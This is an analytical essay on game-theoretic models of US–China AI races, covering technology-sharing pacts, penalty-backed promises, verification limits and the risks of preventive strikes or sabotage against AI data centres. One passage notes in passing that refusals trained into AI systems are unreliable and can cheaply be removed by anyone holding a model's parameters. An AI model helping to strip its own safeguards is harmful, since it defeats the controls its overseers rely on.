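The Goldilocks effect appears when ordinary discoveries are fairly valuable. If they bring little benefit, a wide gap prevents a race, because a distant laggard gives up by itself or the leader keeps sharing just to avoid the accidents the laggard would cause. If they are valuable enough, no gap prevents a race.

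Paying the laggard to stop would be simpler than sharing, but it fails in some cases where sharing works. If the leader pays and keeps its discoveries to itself, the gap widens until the laggard could no longer usefully race, and the leader then has no reason to keep paying. The laggard would anticipate this and resume research shortly before that point. The leader would anticipate that and stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats back to the start, so the deal fails from the outset. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard can take the money and continue its research. Sharing keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat to resume racing stays as strong as it was at the start. In other cases, only payments work.

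The pact can also hold when monitoring is poor. In one variant, the laggard can research in secret while still receiving technology. It has to pay for that research, and an accident would expose it, so it is better off not cheating if transformative AI is far away or accidents are harmful enough. In another variant, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. That deal sometimes holds too, but it may collapse through bad luck, because a leader that has found nothing new for a long time may have nothing left to share, and the laggard cannot distinguish this from cheating.

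Stafford and Trager use the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. The United States and the Soviet Union at first wanted only to ban the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without them, including several that could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between states with nuclear weapons and states without. The final 1968 text added a duty to share civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, and nine have them.

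It is hard to know how much of this the bargain explains. Some studies found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. Many treaty members also had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. A laggard facing a single AI leader might have no such protection.

Neither state in the model can attack, and Stafford and Trager leave conflict and sabotage to future work. The pact could reduce the motive for a strike, since a strike would end the flow of technology. In the example, the technology the laggard expects to receive is worth about 35 to it, while its eventual defeat and the leader's accidents reduce its payoff by about 37. A strike that permanently ended all AI research would therefore gain it only about 2, before subtracting its losses from the strike itself.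 If losing reduced its payoff by 8 per period instead of 4, a pact at a gap of three would prevent a race, but the same strike would gain the laggard about 37. A laggard with good reason to stop racing can therefore still have good reason to attack.

### A promise not to dominate

What the laggard fears in that case is how the leader will behave after it wins. Patell and Guest model a leader that tries to calm this fear, and they make a preventive attack one of the possible moves:

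1. Chance makes the leader either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which.
2. The leader sends a signal, such as a public promise.
3. The laggard sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game.
4. If the laggard waits, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and either uses it to dominate the laggard or does not.

Suppose war costs each side 10, and domination costs the laggard 100. Domination is worth 50 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. Both sides get 0 if neither war nor domination occurs. Without any signal, the laggard attacks if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the leader is aggressive.

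A large enough penalty for breaking the promise can prevent a strike. A penalty of 30 does not deter an aggressive leader, because domination would still bring it a net gain of 20. With a penalty of at least 50, both types of leader make the promise and keep it, so the laggard waits even though it still does not know which type it faces.

This penalty cannot reveal the leader's type. If only restrained leaders made the promise, the laggard would leave them alone and attack the others. An aggressive leader would then make the promise too, because even if it kept its word, it would get 0 instead of −10 from war.

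Spending money doesn't show the laggard that the leader is restrained if the leader spends it regardless of what it does later. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid an attack. An aggressive one would pay up to 60, because avoiding the attack saves it 10 and lets it go on to gain 50. An aggressive leader would therefore pay any price that a restrained one would, so the laggard learns nothing from the expense. Spreading the payments over future years makes no difference if the leader owes them however it behaves.

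To separate the two types, Patell and Guest have to assume that an aggressive leader would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused. It might fear, for example, that the laggard would catch up and become dangerous. If r is the loss from this fear, the laggard can tell the types apart when r is at least the cost of war (here 10) and the penalty is at least the gain from domination plus the cost of war (here 60). An aggressive leader then refuses to promise, because it would get 50 − 60 = −10 from breaking the promise and −r from keeping it, and neither is better than war.

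The laggard attacks every leader that refuses to promise, so separating the types in this way does not bring peace. If r were only 5, the same penalty of 60 would lead both types to make and keep the promise, and there would be no war. A laggard that wants to avoid fighting should therefore care more about the size of the penalty than about the leader's intentions.

A promise must also outlast the government that made it. Suppose the laggard knows the leader is restrained today but believes there is a probability p that the leader will turn aggressive before gaining its advantage. The laggard loses 100p on average if it waits and 10 if it attacks, so it waits only if p is at most 10%. In general, p must be no more than the loss from war divided by the loss from domination. If the risk of such a change were 2% a year, the laggard would wait if the breakthrough were five years away but attack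 if it were six.

Patell and Guest argue that a peace based on penalties can break down if the leader later turns aggressive. But a penalty of 50 would restrain such a leader just as well as one that had been aggressive from the start. The 10% limit applies only if the penalty is too small to restrain the later leader, perhaps because the prospect of power has raised the value of domination above 50. That is a realistic worry, since no official has ever held so much power, and a rival may expect the worst of anyone who does.

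A believable promise from the leader also lowers enmity, e, which depends partly on how the laggard expects the winner to behave. The laggard then has less reason to gamble on unsafe technology in the race, as well as less reason to attack.

The game assumes that the leader will certainly gain a decisive strategic advantage, which gives the laggard more reason to strike. If the laggard instead sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the leader would gain it if it were, it would wait unless it saw more than a 40% chance that the leader would abuse it. Patell and Guest think that doubts like these make restraint much more practical. They add that if the laggard expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to last until then.

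### When an attack can fail

In this game, an attack always succeeds, causes both sides the same loss and settles the dispute. In the table, the attack can fail and the laggard's loss from it varies, but the laggard still loses 100 if it is dominated.

| Attack | Cost to the laggard | Chance that it works | Laggard waits if the chance of domination is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the game | 10 | 100% | 10% |
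| Less reliable | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| Less reliable, and failure makes domination certain | 10 | 50% | 60% |
| Cheap sabotage | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Cheap sabotage that seldom works | 1 | 10% | 10% |

The laggard is more patient when an attack is unreliable, especially if a leader that survives one will want revenge, and less patient when it would lose little by attacking. In the last row, sabotage that fails nine times out of ten is as tempting as a war that always succeeds, because the laggard would lose a tenth as much by trying it. Karl Mueller similarly argues, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, that a state has little reason not to try an attack if it would lose almost nothing by doing so, even when the chance of success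 is tiny.

The assumption of equal costs matters less. Only the laggard's own cost affects its decision to attack. The leader's cost determines how much it would give up to prevent an attack, but a restrained leader loses nothing by keeping a promise backed by a penalty, so it will make one even if an attack would do little damage.

The most important assumption is that an attack ends the game, because an attack that only causes a short delay is worth little to the laggard. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a one-year delay to certain domination would be worth less than 5, too little to justify losing 10 in a war but enough to justify losing 1 through sabotage. The laggard would then face the same decision a year later, against a leader with less reason to keep its promise. In practice, the leader may therefore have to keep its promise through a series of small attacks, which the game does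 not allow for.

### Finding a large enough penalty

The main practical difficulty is finding a penalty for breaking a promise that is as large as the gain from dominating other countries. Patell and Guest doubt that a damaged reputation would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and other governments could do little to a state with a decisive strategic advantage. Congress could increase the political damage by requiring presidents to consult it before using force, but the wording would matter. A 2014 bill, for example, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, whereas an attack carried out with AI might not involve soldiers or might be over in a day.

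The leader could also train its AI systems to refuse to help dominate other countries. Developers cannot yet make such refusals reliable, and anyone who has a model's parameters can cheaply remove the refusals. Weapons that an AI had already helped invent would still work without the AI's help. The AI might also help build a successor that was not trained to refuse.

Patell and Guest describe three more drastic remedies, which they regard as speculative. The first is escrow, in which the leader hands valuable assets to a third party and loses them if it breaks its promise. Returning the assets on a fixed date would not work well, because the leader could attack once it had them back. Computer chips might solve this, since they could stay abroad indefinitely while the leader used them remotely, and the host country could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked. But AI might make the leader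 so rich that the loss would hardly matter, or so strong that it could take the chips back by force.

Another remedy is to build weapons that can only defend. Such a weapon might fire only after detecting an attack, or switch itself off over a rival's territory. These weapons would have to make up enough of the leader's arsenal that it could not dominate anyone with the rest. Both sides would also have an incentive to fool the sensors. The leader might fake an attack to unlock its weapons, while the laggard might hide a real one to keep them locked. A limit on where a weapon works should be easier to trust, because the weapon has to detect only its own location.

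Finally, the penalty could be automatic. If sensors detected a first strike by the leader, a device would disable some of the leader's key assets, such as the power supply of its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. Under it, UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious violations unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended. A very powerful state may find a way to override an automatic penalty if an override exists, but without one, a false alarm could cripple a state that had done nothing wrong. The leader could also build new AI systems without the device.

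Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept such limits today. Weaker measures may satisfy a laggard that already doubts it will ever face domination. The laggard that most needs a guarantee is the hardest to satisfy, because it must believe the penalty will still hurt a leader that nobody else can punish.

### What verification can add

Inspections can show what a leader has built, but not how the leader will use it. Verification therefore helps with a commitment problem only when it confirms either that something will bind the leader later, such as chips held abroad, or that the leader has not yet built the means to dominate anyone.

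Both kinds of check are hard to carry out for AI. According to Patell and Guest, the laggard would need to believe that the leader could not or would not use its known AI systems for domination, and that the leader had no secret ones. To rule out secret systems, inspectors might have to track computing power throughout the leader's territory.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND and Perry World House collection that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look much the same, so inspectors would have to see a great deal to tell them apart. AI is also part of so many military and commercial systems that inspectors would learn other secrets. Coe and Vaynman had modelled this trade-off between detecting violations and protecting secrets for weapons inspections. Nuclear inspections mostly avoid it, because a visit to a power plant reveals little about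 a country's conventional forces. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that an "IAEA for AI" would fail.

People who propose an IAEA for AI have in mind the agency's work as an inspector. The pact in *The IAEA Solution* is closer to the agency's other task, sharing technology, and can sometimes work even if one side cannot monitor the other. But the pact is harder to make work if the technology that the leader shares also has military uses.

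Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI recognisable. Members could require military systems to carry digital watermarks or run on separate hardware, and could withhold technology from countries that refused to follow the rules. Firms might join to protect their sales. American chemical companies had a similar reason to take part in the Chemical Weapons Convention, since staying out could have cost them $600 million a year.

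Vaynman and Volpe state openly that the cartel depends on no member being able to keep a secret lead for long, cheating bringing only a limited advantage, and the first state to build human-level AI being unable to use it to eliminate its rivals. These conditions rule out a decisive strategic advantage. The proposal might make a close competition more stable, but it offers little to a state that is behind and fears domination.

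Miles Brundage, in the same collection, is more hopeful about verifying limits on the most advanced AI systems. A chip can perform only so many calculations per second, and the supply chain for advanced chips is concentrated enough that governments could find out where most of them are. Inspectors could then account for most of a country's computing use and reduce the unexplained remainder to an acceptable level. Such a limit seems easier to verify than a promise about future behaviour, and measuring computing power could reveal less than examining algorithms and data. If the leader broke the limit, the laggard would learn of it in time to respond, unless the leader went on to gain a decisive advantage too quickly.

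### If nuclear weapons still protect the laggard

These remedies would be less necessary if the laggard had less to lose. Fearon argues in his chapter of the collection that advanced AI is unlikely to let one state conquer a rival with well-protected nuclear forces.

To disarm such a rival, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test in advance. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the task harder with decoys or random movements. Missile defence would not be enough to protect the attacker, because the defender could smuggle nuclear devices into the attacker's cities or send them by sea. The United States has a far larger economy and arsenal than North Korea,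 but has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon infers that rapid economic growth from AI would not give a state much power over a nuclear-armed rival.

In Patell and Guest's game, the laggard loses 10 by going to war and 100 if the leader turns on it. If nuclear weapons cut the second loss to 20, the laggard would wait unless it saw more than a 50% chance that the leader would turn on it. If they cut that loss below 10, the laggard would never go to war, and the leader would not need to promise anything.

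Nuclear weapons may protect a laggard's survival better than they protect its share of the wealth. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state can credibly bid high to prevent an invasion. A threat of nuclear war over a tenth of the income from AI, which is all the laggard needed to keep the peace in the two-period example, would be much less credible. The argument also doesn't apply to states without nuclear weapons.

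Fearon thinks dangers that threaten both sides are a better basis for agreement. He expects advanced AI to help small groups make biological and chemical weapons, and thinks the United States and China may have a common interest in preventing this, as the superpowers did in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. But the same AI would be very valuable for medicine and industry, so governments would struggle to detect forbidden work.

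China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI, with a round planned for November, and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Talks alone do not bind a future leader, and private assurances are easy to give. Patell and Guest think regular meetings can still help when governments change, because they give each side new evidence of the other's intentions.

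## Whether states would really attack an AI programme

A leader has reason to share technology or bind itself only if the laggard could hurt it by attacking. In the models, the laggard can attack and knows what it would lose by doing so and how likely it is to succeed, but a real laggard would have to estimate both. A strike makes sense for the laggard if the loss it would suffer from the leader's success, multiplied by the probability it assigns to that loss and by the chance that a strike would prevent it, is greater than what it would lose by striking.

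### What tempts a state to attack

Burdette and Demelash circulated a working paper on this question in May 2025, and RAND later published it as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Clark (2025) summarises the four variables in their framework in *Import AI 430*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research. The table matches each variable with its counterpart in the models.

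| Variable | Counterpart in the models | What would raise the pressure to attack |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | The loss from a rival's success, and the belief that it is coming | Explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage |
| How well prevention would work | The chance that a strike works | A rival programme that depends on a few vulnerable sites |
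| What prevention would cost | The cost of the strike to the attacker | A way to attack without starting a general war |
| How inevitable conflict seems | The chance that the winner would turn on the loser | A rival that seems committed to the state's destruction |

Most race models leave out the last variable because they fix enmity in advance.

These quantities multiply, so one serious doubt can be enough to hold a state back. Suppose a state is 95% sure that its rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, 95% sure that the rival would use it to dominate others, and 95% sure that a strike would prevent this. It would then accept a strike that harmed it up to 86% as much as domination would. If it thought the strike had only a 10% chance of working, that figure would fall to 9%. If it were 50% sure of each of the three, the figure would be 12.5%.

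This helps to explain why Burdette and Demelash, after examining three scenarios for preventive military action, judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. In their worst case, leaders believe that AI will leave them at the mercy of enemies who want to destroy them, and that force can prevent this without a general war. Such leaders "might roll the iron dice", but they would have to hold all of these beliefs at once. Burdette and Demelash ask what would follow politically if rapid AI progress continued, so their judgement does not rest on doubts about the technology.

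A low probability of war is also compatible with the bleaker result of Root's model, mutual sabotage. Two states could interfere with each other's AI projects for years without fighting openly, as long as no attack did enough damage to justify a war.

Burdette and Demelash's other main finding is that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI than to prevent one. This reverses the usual roles, because the attacker is the leader. The four variables may explain why. A state that already has the technology no longer doubts that it is possible, and may be able to use it to attack more effectively. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laggard sees a 30% chance that its rival will gain a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the rival would abuse it, and a 30% chance that a strike would work. If domination would do it 100 units of harm, a strike is worth 4.5 units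 to it, before subtracting what it would lose by striking. Suppose a monopolist sees a 90% chance that its rival will catch up, the same 50% chance of abuse, and a 60% chance that a strike would work. Even if losing the monopoly would do it only 40 units of harm, a strike is worth 10.8.

Clark notes that slow adoption of AI across the economy and the armed forces would reduce the risk of an attack, because a state that was behind would think it still had time to catch up. AI that improved itself and changed the military balance very quickly would increase that risk.

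RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, which draws on the history of power shifts and nuclear proliferation, suggests that uncertainty about the technology could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks while it is unclear how large or near the danger is. For example, if a government expected to lose 5 from a rival's success and now sees a 10% chance of losing 100 instead, its expected loss rises to 14.5, which gives it more reason to attack. But if it doesn't know when the breakthrough will come, it may do better to wait a year and learn more than to start a war that might be unnecessary.

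A more sceptical view is that the loss would be small. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* accepts that AI could make better and faster decisions than people, but argues that on the battlefield it would face many of the same obstacles that make decisive victory between great powers difficult today. If policymakers agree, preventive conflict over AI "should be unlikely".

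If this is right, the danger of invasion is smaller, and AI would also add little to what a leader could demand in peacetime, because it would add little to the leader's chance of winning a war. However, Patell and Guest point out that the United States might face extreme preventive action from adversaries who thought AI could shift the balance of power dramatically, even if it never could.

### Whether the threat of sabotage holds a leader back

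Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed MAIM, think that the laggard has a workable way to attack the leader's programme and that the leader knows it. They compare the advantage a state would have if it alone controlled superintelligence to the conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs, and expect rivals to sabotage the project before the state gains that control. In 2025, they thought states were already approaching a stalemate in which none would dare to try for a monopoly on superintelligence.

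This claim is hard to test by looking for attacks, because there would be none if the threat worked and none if the laggard had no intention of attacking. The leader's behaviour distinguishes the two cases, since a deterred leader should hold back. The United States and China sped up their race in 2024 and 2025. Either they did not see each other's progress as a bid for dominance, or the threat was too weak to slow them down.

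Mazarr thinks it is too weak, because neither side could hit hundreds of targets without nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) had already made this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

If the laggard has to destroy every site, its chance of success falls quickly as the number of sites grows. Suppose each site is attacked once, with an independent 90% chance of being destroyed. The chance of destroying every site is then 59% with five sites, 12% with 20, and almost zero with 100. But if the leader needs most of its sites to finish a large training run, the laggard can miss many of them and still cause a delay. With 100 sites, it would almost certainly destroy more than half.

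Mazarr's objection is therefore strongest if the leader can move its work to sites that survive an attack. To make that possible, Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres if progress depends on ever larger amounts of computing power. Clark describes this as making an attack more costly. In the models, these measures mainly reduce the chance that a strike works, although an attacker that needed a larger strike would also face higher costs.

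A cyberattack could sabotage many sites at once, since a single flaw in widely used software might give access to them all. Rendall and colleagues consider it unclear whether cyberattacks would be enough. Cyberattacks are also awkward to use as a threat, because a laggard that proved it could corrupt the leader's training runs would help the leader find and fix the weakness. Japan had the same difficulty with its war plan in 1904. The laggard can demonstrate a missile without making it useless, but a missile strike is more likely than a cyberattack to start a war.

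Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium as an alternative to threats. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would watch Chinese progress closely, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and become better at withstanding attacks and accidents. It would hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure, and keep enough means of retaliation that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. Mazarr concedes that the promises would not be enough alone, because the two countries trust each other too little.

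In the worked strike game, parts of this strategy would have the side effect of making the laggard gamble on unsafe technology again if they protected the leader too well. Mazarr has a good reply, because he expects AI to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would make losing the race less damaging. In the game, a laggard whose enmity is 0.5 neither strikes nor gambles when its strikes have only a 20% chance of working. The advice to protect data centres is therefore safest if Mazarr is also right about how AI will develop.

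*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) combines protection with a more direct way of lowering enmity. It proposes that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster during the race, not to win it or slow it down. The countermeasures would reduce what the United States stood to lose if China pulled ahead, and so reduce its reason to attack. By the same reasoning, an American government that wanted to avoid a Chinese strike should welcome good Chinese defences, although few governments see a rival's defences that way.

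### Risking nuclear war without choosing it

A strike on a nuclear power might be too dangerous even if it would probably work. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Training an AI system does not look like preparing for an invasion, and a government would have to explain to its own people why it had risked their lives to stop the training.

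But risking a nuclear war is different from choosing one. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States took this risk during the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's best AI systems were clearly in an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which AI rapidly builds better AI.

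A simple calculation shows how much that evidence could matter. Suppose a conventional strike might escalate to nuclear war. If it doesn't, it has a 50% chance of permanently preventing a breakthrough that would otherwise let the attacker's rival dominate it. The table gives the highest risk of escalation the attacker would accept, ignoring the strike's other downsides.

| Belief that the breakthrough is coming | If nuclear war is as bad as domination | If it is twice as bad | If it is five times as bad |
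|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 3% | 1% |
| 50% | 33% | 14% | 5% |
| 95% | 90% | 31% | 10% |

A government that considers nuclear war five times as bad as domination would still accept a 10% risk of nuclear war if it were nearly sure the breakthrough was coming. It would accept only a much smaller risk if a strike would delay the breakthrough just briefly.

The columns depend on what a government means by domination. Delaney counts China as "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party has been ousted or if China is no longer a great power. Party leaders might regard being ousted as nearly as bad as a nuclear war, at least for themselves, but many countries have lived with losing great-power status.

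Belief in the danger could also change quickly. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would attack, partly because they consider superintelligence only a theoretical possibility for now. But they suggest that the early stages of an intelligence explosion may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in building AI. A government could move from the first row of the table to the second even if its rival's intentions stayed the same.

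The Cuban missile crisis supports only part of the argument. The United States blockaded the island instead of bombing the missile sites, and the two sides then reached a settlement. Kennedy risked nuclear war to improve his bargaining position, and each side could see when the other had backed down. A halt to work on an algorithm is harder to confirm than the removal of missiles from an island, so a laggard that provoked a similar crisis over AI would find it harder to know when to end it.

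Rendall and colleagues also describe ways a race could lead to war without a planned attack on an AI programme. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and they think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. A concession over Taiwan could shift future power as well as territory, which makes it harder for either side to trust that the other would stop there. Finland's refusal to give up islands to Stalin in 1939 is a similar case.

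Secret sabotage could cause a war by creating private information. The sabotaged state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised, while the saboteur knew it had an advantage. Both could expect to do well in a fight. An attack meant to slow a rival's research could therefore make a later crisis over something else more dangerous.

A race may also encourage states to automate nuclear decisions, which Rendall and colleagues think could appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If an automated system were more likely to retaliate, a strike would be riskier for the attacker, and a well-informed attacker would be more cautious. But if an attack or a false warning of one occurred, there would be less time to correct a mistake.

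### What exercises and recent attacks show

RAND's exercises on advanced AI offer some evidence about how officials might reason. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the US president in a crisis, in meetings led by a simulated national security adviser. They first learned from intelligence reports that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build human-level AI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company announced that it had reached what it considered human-level AI, and asked the government for support.

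Participants who thought the first country to succeed would gain an advantage called for a more aggressive response, even though it would mean cutting short the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on this also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but might make a crisis with China more dangerous. This fits the models, in which states attack because of what they expect to lose if a rival succeeds.

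The exercise is weaker evidence about attacks themselves, because an aggressive response could mean accelerating American research as well as interfering with China's, and participants did not face the consequences of their advice. But it shows how much can depend on technical judgements made in a hurry. Participants had to decide whether China's timetable and the company's claim were believable, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a lead would last.

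In the exercise, participants who worried most about safety were more willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. In the worked strike game, by contrast, fear of an accident makes a strike more attractive to the laggard. The laggard cannot negotiate an agreement of this kind in the game, so the game may overstate how far a shared danger would push states towards sabotage.

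Clark concludes from Burdette and Demelash's work that explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more likely to attack, but that leaving them ignorant would be hard to defend. Predd and colleagues give some reason to think that the effect depends on what leaders are told. Leaders who hear only that the winner takes everything have a reason to act quickly, but also hearing that a rushed project could harm everyone would give them a reason to negotiate.

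In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. The attacks show that a state is willing to hit commercial computing sites. They also show that ordinary weapons can reach such sites, which is some evidence about one part of a strike's chance of success.

Iran's strikes on data centres are limited evidence of whether a strike could stop an AI programme, since damaging a company's regional data centres is much easier than preventing a country from training its most advanced systems. Iran was also already in a conflict, so it did not have to weigh the consequences of starting one, and neither country it hit has nuclear weapons. A Chinese strike on data centres in the United States, or an American strike on those in China, would begin a war between nuclear powers. The historical attacks on nuclear programmes are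 limited evidence for the same reason. Bas and Coe's record covers states that were still trying to get their first bomb, so none of the targets could have retaliated with one.

Some American analysts want the government to plan for a strike anyway. In 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official now at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged the government to study how it could stop China from reaching human-level AI first. His options range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, possibly before China had succeeded. Officials would need to decide which sites to hit, which weapons to use and what intelligence would justify an attack, and to consider the risk of a general war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, replied that striking data centres over how China might use them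 in future would be the height of recklessness.

A proposal to study an option is poor evidence that a government would use it, but the case Stokes has in mind suggests why one might. The United States is some months ahead, and the danger is a surprise Chinese breakthrough. This is closer to Burdette and Demelash's state that attacks to keep its lead than to the laggard that attacks to escape defeat. If China learned that the United States was preparing such strikes, it would have less reason to believe that holding back would keep it safe.

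Stokes also suggests stealing China's technology, an option that the strike models leave out. Theft doesn't stop the rival, but it reduces the loss from the rival's success and is less likely to start a war. In the worked game, a strike on a racing leader raises the laggard's payoff by a net 0.1. Suppose the laggard could instead try to steal the technology, and that the attempt lowered its payoff by 0.01 but gave it a 40% chance of drawing level and then winning half the time. Theft would then raise its payoff by a net 0.11, slightly more than the strike. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts think espionage could make any lead short-lived, in which case the laggard would have little reason to attack. The two states would then be nearly level, and if neither had learned to use the technology safely, each would have a strong reason to cut corners on safety.
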